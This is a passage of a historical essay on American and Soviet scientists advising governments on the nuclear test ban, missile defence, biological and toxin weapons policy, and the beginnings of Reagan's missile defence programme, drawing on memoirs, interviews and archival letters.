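Meanwhile, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, had taken up Teller's question of how a country might hide a test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. Albert Latter and his colleagues proposed firing the bomb in the center of a very large cavity, so that the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. They calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

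Another panel appointed by Killian, under Lloyd Berkner, thought that a tenfold reduction was more likely. In March 1960 American researchers confirmed the principle by setting off chemical explosions in cavities, but the reduction was less than 300-fold. They had not shown that anyone could dig such a hole easily or in secret. One American project to make a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons had overspent its $3.2 million budget by 1965 without starting on the cavity. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call the factor of 300 an exaggerated claim by opponents of a ban. Bethe supported a ban but accepted the physics, and in late 1959 he helped Latter present the theory to Soviet scientists. He recalled that they seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

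### One set of records, two conclusions

Bethe gave his presentation at a second technical conference, held in Geneva in November and December 1959 to discuss the Hardtack data. The scientists disagreed about nearly everything, including whether the American seismometers met the standard they had agreed on in 1958.

The most important dispute concerned the relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the strength of its waves. From the same explosions, the two sides derived different formulas, in which *M* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

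- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 20-kiloton explosion, the formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton, the logarithm is zero and they give 3.65 and 4.2. That gap of about half a unit greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes that might be mistaken for a one-kiloton bomb. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000 in their final report.

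The formulas differed partly because the Soviet side excluded some readings. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, a layer in the Earth's upper mantle spreads the seismic waves out and makes them unusually weak. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko argued that readings from this "shadow zone" unfairly lowered the average. The American mathematician John Tukey answered that other statisticians would look at anyone who used the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way". Richards and Zavales report that, in later measurements, a one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, midway between the two formulas, and about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site, above both.

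Barth found no sign in the conference transcripts that either side was arguing in bad faith. Yet the scientists divided by nationality on the technical questions, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. The data were so limited that honest specialists could interpret them in ways that suited their governments, and the conference ended without a joint conclusion.

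### The number of inspections

Each American finding led Western negotiators to want more inspections. The Hardtack analysis raised the estimated number of seismic events that seismologists could not identify, and any of these might require an inspection. Under the muffling theory, even a very small event might be a large bomb exploded in a cavity. The theory also gave opponents of a ban an objection that more inspections could not resolve, because inspectors cannot visit an explosion that nobody has detected.

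Soviet leaders regarded inspection as spying, and they had some reason to. In January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers spoke privately of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also opposed inspection because foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the two sides agree on a fixed number of inspection visits a year, so that no visit would need a vote that could be vetoed. This changed the purpose of inspection from checking every suspicious event to deterring cheating. In February 1960, while Kistiakowsky was in the White House, the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and to inspect perhaps 30 per cent of the unidentified events. If inspectors chose events at random and always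 recognised a test site, they would have a 30 per cent chance of catching a single secret test and about an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one in a series of five. A country developing a new weapon would probably need a series of tests.

The Americans thought that this meant about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. In July the Soviet side offered three.

| | American demand | Soviet offer |
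|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of earthquakes | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure fell partly because of research the Berkner panel had recommended. By 1962 scientists had found that seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five or ten times more clearly than those at the surface. They had also found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated from records from 1932 and 1936. Some results supported a higher figure. In December 1961 the United States fired a three-kiloton bomb called Gnome in a New Mexico salt formation, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it. But seismologists using only the signals estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350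 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, that error would have classed Gnome as an earthquake and exempted it from inspection.

Scientists also carried messages between the governments, and one seems to have gone wrong. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections, because he believed the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had said that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Carl Kaysen, who worked on the negotiations in Kennedy's White House, offered another explanation for the Soviet belief in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He had heard that Wiesner and Kistiakowsky, in informal talks, had given Soviet scientists the impression that Washington would accept three. Kaysen stressed that he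 knew this only second-hand.

A similar misunderstanding arose over the "black boxes", sealed automatic seismometers that might replace foreign staff on Soviet soil. Three American and three Soviet scientists had endorsed the idea in September at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences for scientists from both blocs. Khrushchev mistook it for a British proposal that Washington had accepted. Kennedy had to explain that the American signatories spoke only for themselves and that none was a seismologist.

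The misunderstanding did harm because Khrushchev felt he had made a concession and received nothing for it. According to Wiesner, Khrushchev later told an American reporter that he had not dared ask his colleagues for a higher number of inspections, since they would have said Kennedy was playing him for a fool. But the misunderstanding did not create the gap between the two sides, because the Soviet Union had first offered three inspections in 1960, more than two years before these conversations. It withdrew that offer in late 1961. At most, the conversations explain why Khrushchev revived the offer and why he was so angry when it failed.

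The disputed numbers of inspections had little technical meaning by then. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner said most people around him doubted anyone would ever carry out an inspection. They wanted a quota mainly so that opponents at home could not say the Russians were testing in secret and nobody could check. He thought five inspections would have been a sensible compromise. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, but they never did.

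### Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests out

Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In January 1963 Teller told influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. In March, Romney told a congressional committee that the proposed network could detect most tests down to one kiloton in granite, but that a test in loose soil might have to reach 20 kilotons to be detected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any ban that would stop them from developing new weapons. Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections, the treaty would probably have failed in the Senate.

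A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided the problem, because each country could watch for those tests with its own instruments, without inspectors on foreign soil. The United States had offered versions of this ban in 1959 and 1962, but Khrushchev had refused them because they allowed underground testing to continue. On 2 July 1963 he announced that he would accept such a ban.

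Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow and told him to seek a complete ban first. Harriman's party included the seismologist Frank Press, whose research had helped show that detection was easier than people had thought. Kaysen recalled that Press telephoned every Soviet geophysicist he knew and found them all out of town. Press concluded that the Soviet side did not want to discuss underground tests and went home within days. The negotiators finished on 25 July with a text close to the Western draft of 1962. It had five short articles and did not mention verification. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

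Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Seismologists used records of those explosions to improve their methods. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. They also think the Geneva network, which was never built, would have performed far better than its designers promised.

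### Fallout, Cuba and the leaders' own wishes

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in his history of the movement against nuclear weapons that public protest produced the treaty. The best evidence for this view is that the treaty banned only the tests that spread radioactive fallout.

Fallout became a worldwide issue on 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo was about twice as powerful as its designers expected. Ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Waldman (2026), in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, writes that Strauss assured the public that radiation would soon return almost to normal, though scientists then knew little about the long-term effects. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, took up the idea of a test ban.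 By the early 1960s women were marching outside the White House so regularly that Kennedy would tell Wiesner, "Your ladies are out there again." Wiesner also recalled telling Kennedy one wet day that rain washed fallout out of the air. Kennedy looked out of the window, asked whether there was fallout in the rain outside, then sat silent for a long time.

Protest explains why a ban was on the agenda and why politicians valued even a partial one. It explains the timing less well, since fallout had alarmed people for nine years and Khrushchev had twice rejected an atmospheric ban. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably would not have been enough, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race were also important. Kaysen and Wiesner, who both worked for Kennedy during the crisis, also believed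 that the crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to take risks for an agreement.

Both leaders had other reasons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped that a treaty would isolate China, which was close to testing a bomb. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and worried about West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons. None of these reasons came from American science advisers. Since Khrushchev made the decisive change in 1963, a partial treaty might well have followed the Cuban crisis whatever PSAC had said in 1958.

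Kennedy may have underestimated public support for a test ban. When he toured the western states after the Moscow talks, audiences cheered when he mentioned the treaty. According to Wiesner, he came back feeling that he would probably have fought harder for a complete ban if he had known how much support there was.

### What access to the White House added

The advisers had the most effect in 1958, when they could answer a question Eisenhower wanted answered. They had less when the obstacle was political. Wiesner, who saw Kennedy often, argued strongly in 1962 that the United States had no military need to resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy resumed it anyway, under pressure from Congress, the military and the laboratories, and Wiesner admitted that he could not fault the president's political judgement. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, judge that the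 policy changes in the American proposals of 1961 probably came more from Kennedy's new appointees, including Wiesner, than from the technical review he ordered, because the same scientists who had advised Eisenhower carried out that review.

The advisers' most lasting achievement was persuading the government to pay for better seismological evidence. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funds. The Berkner panel called for about $18 million a year in improvements, and the Defense Department increased its spending accordingly. The money paid for about 125 standard stations around the world and for research that led the United States to demand fewer inspections. Outsiders could not easily have secured such a programme, and they could not have corrected the Air Force's estimates without seeing them. The programme still took years to produce results,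 and Soviet leaders did not let American seismologists set up instruments near a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan until 1986.

The delay favoured the opponents of a ban. Supporters had to show that every plausible way of cheating would fail, while opponents needed only one that might work. Latter needed only a calculation to propose hiding a test in a big hole, but refuting the idea required years of drilling and test explosions. Bethe and Killian, as honest advisers, had to report unfavourable findings as soon as they learned of them, and some of those findings turned out to be wrong. In March 1963, when the earthquake estimates had already been much reduced, Romney still told Congress that a cavity might weaken a signal by a factor of 200, although nobody had yet tested this with a nuclear explosion.

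## Missile defence and biological weapons, 1964 to 1973

A shield against nuclear weapons has to stop almost every warhead, so critics of missile defence needed to find only one affordable way to get a warhead through. This gave supporters of arms control the same advantage that opponents of a test ban had enjoyed. Many of the critics were government advisers, and some argued in public against the presidents they served. In the same years Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked against biological weapons mainly by writing privately to a former colleague who worked in the White House.

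### Why a defence might fail

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors at them. The American designs of the 1960s used two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor, Spartan and Sprint. Spartan was designed to hit warheads above the atmosphere, so one site could cover a large region. Sprint was designed to destroy them in the last seconds of their fall and could protect only the area around its launchers.

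Above the atmosphere there is no air resistance, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If a missile releases one warhead and nine balloons that look like it on radar, the defender must fire at all ten objects to be sure of stopping one bomb, and a balloon costs far less than an interceptor. As the objects fall, the air slows the balloons more than the warhead and so reveals which is which, but by then only the Sprint interceptor has time to reach the warhead. An attacker can also scatter strips of wire that reflect radar. Exploding a bomb at high altitude ionises the air and can blind the radar for minutes, and the defender's own interceptors could have the same effect.

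The critics also argued that building a defence would lead the rival to build more missiles. A government cannot know how well its enemy's defence will work, so to be safe it assumes the defence will work well and adds enough missiles to overwhelm it. The enemy then responds by adding more missiles of its own. A weak defence might also make a crisis more dangerous. It could perhaps stop the few missiles a country had left after being struck first, which would make striking first more tempting.

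*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), a study of how these ideas spread, quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg on how odd they seemed to most senior officers. The theory implied that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and should leave its own cities undefended even if it learned how to defend them.

### McNamara's advisers and the Sentinel system

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, came to accept both arguments. He warned of "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons programmes and of an "action-reaction phenomenon" between the two powers. Several of his advisers had reached similar views earlier. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said a 1957 study of civil defence had convinced him that no programme could protect the population in a nuclear war. In 1964 Wiesner and Herbert York, a former Pentagon director of research, argued against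 missile defence in a magazine article. Paul Nitze, then secretary of the navy, called it "outrageous".

In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like a missile interceptor, known in the West as Galosh. By the end of 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators were pressing President Johnson to build an American missile defence system. In January 1967 Johnson called in every past and present White House science adviser and Pentagon research director. He asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy one, and none of them recommended deploying one.

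Johnson first tried to negotiate. In June 1967 he met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain why both countries should limit their missile defences. Kosygin was indignant because he thought that defensive weapons saved lives and that the talks should be about offensive ones. In a speech that September, McNamara explained at length why a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then announced a light system, called Sentinel, to defend against a possible Chinese attack. It would have fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

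This case is hard to reconcile with the view that trust and knowledge of the specific problem together bring influence. Johnson's advisers had both, agreed with one another, and had the secretary of defense on their side. But Johnson expected an election in 1968 and did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. The advisers probably helped keep the system small, since the Joint Chiefs had wanted a much larger one aimed at the Soviet Union.

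### Garwin, Bethe and the fight in Congress

In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other cheap devices could defeat Sentinel, and argued that a defence would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. Johnson had already heard the argument in private and set it aside. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had turned the Teller-Ulam idea into a design for the 1952 hydrogen bomb test. He had been a member of PSAC, the White House science committee, until 1965 and still worked on its panels. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, he describes the article as a "physics-based public summary of our work in PSAC panels".

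The article might have had little effect on its own. But late in 1968 the army began to prepare sites near Chicago, Boston, Seattle and other cities, and residents discovered that Sentinel would put nuclear weapons in their suburbs. Local scientists helped to organise the protests. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same interceptors and radars mainly to protect missile silos in thinly populated states. This met the residents' objection but strengthened the technical criticism, because engineers had designed the equipment to defend cities.

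Congress then heard scientists on both sides, though not in equal numbers. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on such matters opposed it. Michael Brenner, a political scientist whom Adler quotes, thought the critics were effective because they separated questions that science could answer from those that required political judgement.

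The Pentagon also cited experts. John Foster, its research director, said that a committee of outside scientists had found that Safeguard's equipment would do what the department wanted. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, replied that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) opens its chapter on the missile defence debate with both statements.

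In August 1969 a Senate amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50 to 50 tie, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added his own vote against it. Congress would normally have approved such a weapon with little debate, but the scientists' opposition brought Safeguard within one vote of defeat in the Senate.

### Pugwash and the Soviet change of mind

While Americans argued among themselves, some also made the case to Soviet scientists. The main forum was the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. *Advising national governments* (Holdren 2025) describes invitation-only meetings, closed to the press, at which eminent scientists discussed nuclear dangers. Participants did not represent their governments, but senior advisers from both sides attended and reported the main conclusions to their leaders. Soviet scientists needed the state's approval to attend, so they were never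 independent, but their government was also more likely to listen to them.

At a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Murray Gell-Mann, a leading physicist, gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race. From 1965 a smaller Soviet-American group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years to discuss disarmament. Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro suggests that the scientists' arguments had not yet reached the top of the Soviet government, or had not convinced it.

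By 1970 Soviet negotiators were offering to limit missile defences before anything else. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972 in which each country promised not to defend its whole territory and to have no more than two sites, with a hundred interceptors at each site. Each country would use its own satellites and radars to check the other's compliance, so the treaty avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a complete test ban. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

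Adler argues that a group of American experts was largely responsible for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In his account, strategists and scientists, many of them at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. The American government adopted their ideas as its negotiating position, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. He calls the group an "epistemic community", although he admits that it was several factions with some common ground. He thinks these experts did more than advise on the treaty, because they also shaped what both governments wanted.

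The claim is convincing for the United States, where the argument passed from the experts' writings to McNamara and then to the American proposals, but it is less certain for the Soviet Union. Adler himself lists other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign. They believed the Americans were well ahead in technology and saw that missiles carrying several warheads were about to change the strategic balance. They also hoped to secure equality with the United States, improve relations with the West and save money for the civilian economy. Scholars he cites also date a change in Soviet military doctrine to 1966, or even to 1964 and 1965, which makes it hard to separate the influence of foreign teaching from the Soviets' own rethinking.

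The Nixon administration argued instead that Safeguard gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. If so, the scientists who nearly stopped Safeguard in 1969 might have prevented the treaty they wanted had they succeeded. This explanation can't be tested properly, but the Soviet Union did show interest in limiting defences soon after Congress funded an American one. The experts' most certain contribution was to the form of the agreement. Leaders with all the motives on Adler's list could have chosen to limit offensive missiles first, as Kosygin wanted, and it took an unfamiliar theory to persuade them to start with defences.

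### Meselson and the review of germ weapons

Doty also brought Meselson into government, nominating him in 1963 for a summer post at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. A colonel there showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason not to develop them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon that could kill a city's population.

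Meselson wrote papers on the subject for several years with little result. Then Nixon made Henry Kissinger his national security adviser. Kissinger had worked in the building next to Meselson's at Harvard, and they knew each other from lunches, a monthly arms control seminar and a Pugwash meeting at which Meselson drove him around. By Meselson's account, they met by chance at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing" and Meselson promised him some papers.

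Letters from the time confirm the connection but suggest a less close friendship. When *The New York Times* called Meselson a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger, he wrote to Kissinger that he wished it were true but did not even know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived. Meselson Archive's *1969*, an index of his correspondence, also records that he declined a post in the administration in January 1969.

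Meselson did not start the review that led to Nixon's decision. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review in April 1969, Kissinger supported the request, and Nixon's staff ordered a study from the departments. Meselson remembers giving Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed to Nixon. But Kissinger's thank-you letter is dated 23 June, after the study had begun, so the novel can at most have increased Nixon's interest.

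Meselson also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in a closed briefing on 30 April, that decisions about these weapons would affect the military dangers the country faced years later. On 25 July he and Doty chaired a meeting of 29 specialists in Massachusetts. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, which had co-sponsored the meeting, reported its main ideas in a letter to Kissinger a month later. The group thought the effects of germ weapons were too uncertain for them to add anything to the nuclear deterrent. It was also interested in a proposal by James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States give them up without waiting for other countries.

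Nixon announced a policy close to this on 25 November. The United States renounced all use of biological weapons, limited its research to defence and supported a British draft treaty to ban them. It also promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and Nixon said he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of gas and germs in war.

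The November policy resembled the July proposal but may not have come from it, since the British had already presented their draft in Geneva. Ideas from the July meeting could have reached Kissinger through Michael Guhin, a member of his staff. Documents show that Guhin attended the meeting, corresponded with Meselson about a paper on the Geneva Protocol and briefed Kissinger before the departments met in October. Meselson also gave Kissinger studies of the high risk and limited usefulness of biological weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

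On the evening of the announcement, Meselson asked Kissinger whether his paper had been of any use. According to the White House note of their telephone call, Kissinger said it had, because "it showed the outside and inside communities working together". He added that doing it quietly had made objections hard to organise. Kissinger was being polite to a caller who had just praised the decision to two newspapers, but his answer suggests that he valued Meselson's support as much as his analysis. Nine days later, Kissinger's staff prepared a memorandum for Nixon listing compliments from Meselson, Doty, Wiesner and others, several of whom had opposed the president on missile defence.

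### What else explains the decision

Within the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, but Defense Secretary Laird was willing to give up offensive preparations. He told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", which lumped chemical warfare together with biological research. Separating the two made it easier to give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones. According to Meselson, the armed services had shown little interest in buying biological weapons, partly because commanders did not know the dose that would infect a person and so could not plan an attack.

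Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* explains Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons differently. Secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a large scale, and American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. On this reading, Nixon renounced the weapons to persuade those countries, misleadingly, that they were useless. This reasoning is close to Meselson's 1963 argument, but planners could have reached it without him.

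The public was angrier about chemical weapons than biological ones. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and in July 1969 a leak of nerve agent on Okinawa made more than twenty Americans ill. Many countries also criticised the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon responded mostly by renouncing biological weapons. He kept a stock of lethal chemicals for retaliation and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so the armed forces gave up very little that they were using.

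Nixon might well have renounced germ weapons without Meselson, given Laird's request, the weak military case and the need to respond to critics. Meselson's influence is easier to see in a smaller decision that followed. The November statement did not mention toxins, poisons such as botulinum toxin that living things make. Chemists might one day make them without the organism, and officials disagreed about whether the new policy covered them. According to Meselson, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, the State Department wanted to give them up, and Kissinger had drafted a compromise that would allow those made by chemists.

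In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger an eight-page paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*. He advised basing the decision on toxins' usefulness to the army rather than on how they were defined. Nerve agents act quickly and penetrate the skin, so enemy troops must wear heavy protective suits. Toxins often act slowly and do not penetrate the skin, so a mask is enough protection. They would therefore kill many unprotected civilians while hardly slowing an army. A toxin programme would also require the United States to keep secret laboratories and production plants, which other countries would take as evidence that it was still making germ weapons. Meselson also argued that the programme would damage Nixon's credibility, quoting a *Washington Post* editorial that said the president could scarcely have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

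Guhin summarised the paper for Kissinger, including the line about botulism, before Kissinger and Meselson were due to meet on 11 February. On 14 February the White House announced that Nixon had renounced toxins however they were made. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president. The story is second-hand and more than fifty years old, and Meselson misremembered the editorial when he told it, but the documents support its outline. Members of Congress had also complained about the omission of toxins, so Nixon had heard the political argument elsewhere, but Meselson's paper gave him military reasons for acting on it.

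### The Soviet programme

More than seventy countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but, within about two years, created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed such weapons. The network eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

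Meselson had predicted in his toxins paper that after a convincing American renunciation, foreign supporters of these weapons could no longer argue that the other side was making them. That did not happen in the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson thought their explanation plausible for years, but in 1992 he led an expedition that disproved it by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

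The Soviet deception does not show that the advice of 1969 was wrong, since the United States gave up little of military value and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But Meselson, who understood microbiology and American policy very well, could not know from that expertise what Soviet leaders would do under a treaty that nobody could verify.

### Public dissent and the end of PSAC

Nixon's relations with his official science advisers went less smoothly. They clashed with him over missile defence and also over the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. In March 1969, Garwin led a review for Nixon that recommended ending government support for the project. The White House kept the report secret and continued the project. Garwin then testified against it before Congress, and Congress ended the funding in 1971.

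Nixon abolished PSAC and the White House science office in January 1973. Stever (2002), who directed the National Science Foundation and inherited some of their duties, says in his memoir, *In War and Peace*, that public opposition from members and consultants was certainly an immediate reason. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, agrees and treats the quarrel as part of the wider break between scientists and the government over Vietnam. The committee survived for more than three years after the Safeguard vote, so missile defence alone does not explain the timing. Nixon had also just won re-election and was reducing the White House staff.

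The argument for advisers staying silent in public is that presidents will not speak freely to someone who may testify against them. *Mr. President, What About...?*, The Scientist's report on a later meeting of science advisers, says that advice must stay confidential to be useful, but that the advisers' authority depends on public acceptance of their expertise. An official can exploit both the secrecy and the public's trust by citing a report the public cannot read. If Drell had said nothing when Foster misdescribed the Safeguard committee's findings, he would have appeared to endorse the error.

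Some advisers tried to avoid a conflict of loyalties by resigning. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, had helped to design an electronic barrier that he hoped would reduce the fighting in Vietnam, but the military used it to increase the fighting. According to Bridger, he left government service quietly. By staying silent, he remained loyal to the people he had advised but did not help the public judge the war.

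Garwin kept his advice to the president private but discussed the unclassified facts in public. This was reasonable, because Congress also had to decide about these projects and needed competent witnesses. But a president could hardly be expected to see much difference between a private panel's conclusions and a magazine article that summarised its work. Public dissent probably did more than private advice to stop the airliner, but later presidents bore much of the harm. Primack and von Hippel describe PSAC's main purpose as checking the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. Bridger finds that later advisers more often came from military and industrial backgrounds, and that officials frequently expected them to approve decisions already made.

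### Wilson's criticism of the arms controllers

The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the earlier advisers were independent either. In his book *Strange Stability* (2025), he argues that the scientists who promoted arms control protected the arsenals they claimed to restrain. Their central idea was "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side has a reason to strike first because the other could always retaliate. It became an argument for placing missiles in hardened silos and submarines. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson says that strategists were calling for protected missiles before they had the theory, and that they later applied it inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

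Wilson finds those reasons in the advisers' employment. Many worked for weapons contractors or military laboratories, and he says they always recommended more research into better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and likely to be unstable, which suited the organisations that paid them. In *Strange Stability*, a review of the book, Matias (2026) adds that in Wilson's account even rules on conflicts of interest ended up protecting the advisers from scrutiny. Wilson says some advisers served these interests without realising it, so this form of capture does not require dishonesty.

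The best reply comes from the missile defence debate. Safeguard was worth billions of dollars to contractors, yet scientists with defence ties of their own helped bring it within one vote of defeat. The treaty then limited it so severely that the army closed its only site within months of completing it. If employment determined advice, Garwin and Bethe should have supported the system. Wilson's evidence also shows more clearly that the advisers' views suited their employers than that the employers caused those views. A scientist with no contracts could have doubted that inspectors would find every hidden bomb, and the same doubt appears in the 1946 plan for international control.

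The reply is incomplete, because the treaty allowed research on missile defence to continue and put no limit on the number of warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. It kept deploying them after the treaty removed that reason, and its number of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the decade.

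## Reagan's and Gorbachev's physicists, 1982 to 1993

In 1982, ten years after the signing of the treaty limiting missile defences, Edward Teller asked President Reagan to support a new kind of defence. Teller's laboratory at Livermore was working on a laser powered by a nuclear bomb, which it called Excalibur. The bomb's radiation would excite the atoms in thin rods around it, and the atoms would release that energy as narrow beams of X-rays. Each rod would send its beam towards a missile in the instant before the explosion destroyed the device.

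Reagan had been interested in missile defence for years. A briefing at Livermore in 1967, when he was governor of California, reportedly impressed him (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). The historian Peter Westwick writes in *Remembering Reagan and SDI* (2008) that by 1980 Reagan had heard about new defensive concepts, including Teller's, from various sources. Teller was frustrated that he had no personal access to the president until September 1982.

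In the summer of 1982, Edward Teller told William Buckley in a television interview that he had not seen Reagan since the inauguration. Teller later told WGBH that somebody showed Reagan the film of the interview and an invitation followed. He had also written to Reagan on 23 July, asking for an extra $55 million for the research. The White House replied on 19 August that the president agreed new technology "should be seriously examined" and looked forward to a meeting (Reagan Library, *Folder 48 (08/10/1982-08/20/1982)*, 2025).

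Reagan and Teller met on 14 September. Reagan (1982), in *Diary Entry*, wrote that Teller was "pushing an exciting idea" to use nuclear weapons with lasers to destroy enemy missiles far above the Earth without harming anything else. He wrote nothing about cost, dates or whether the device worked. Teller told WGBH that he had less than half an hour, spoke only in general terms and could hardly believe he had made any difference. But he gave that interview in the late 1980s, when a former colleague was disputing his claims about the laser, so he had a reason to play down the meeting.

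### The speech of March 1983

Other people brought missile defence back to Reagan that winter. Late in 1982 Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, and Admiral James Watkins, the chief of naval operations, prepared a briefing paper, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*. At a lunch with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February 1983, Watkins told Reagan that defensive technology was advancing quickly. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, described the result as "a super idea" for the country to start research on a weapon that would "protect our people not avenge them". Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that a group of outside advisers, including former deputy secretary of defense David Packard, also told him early that year that the idea seemed technically feasible.

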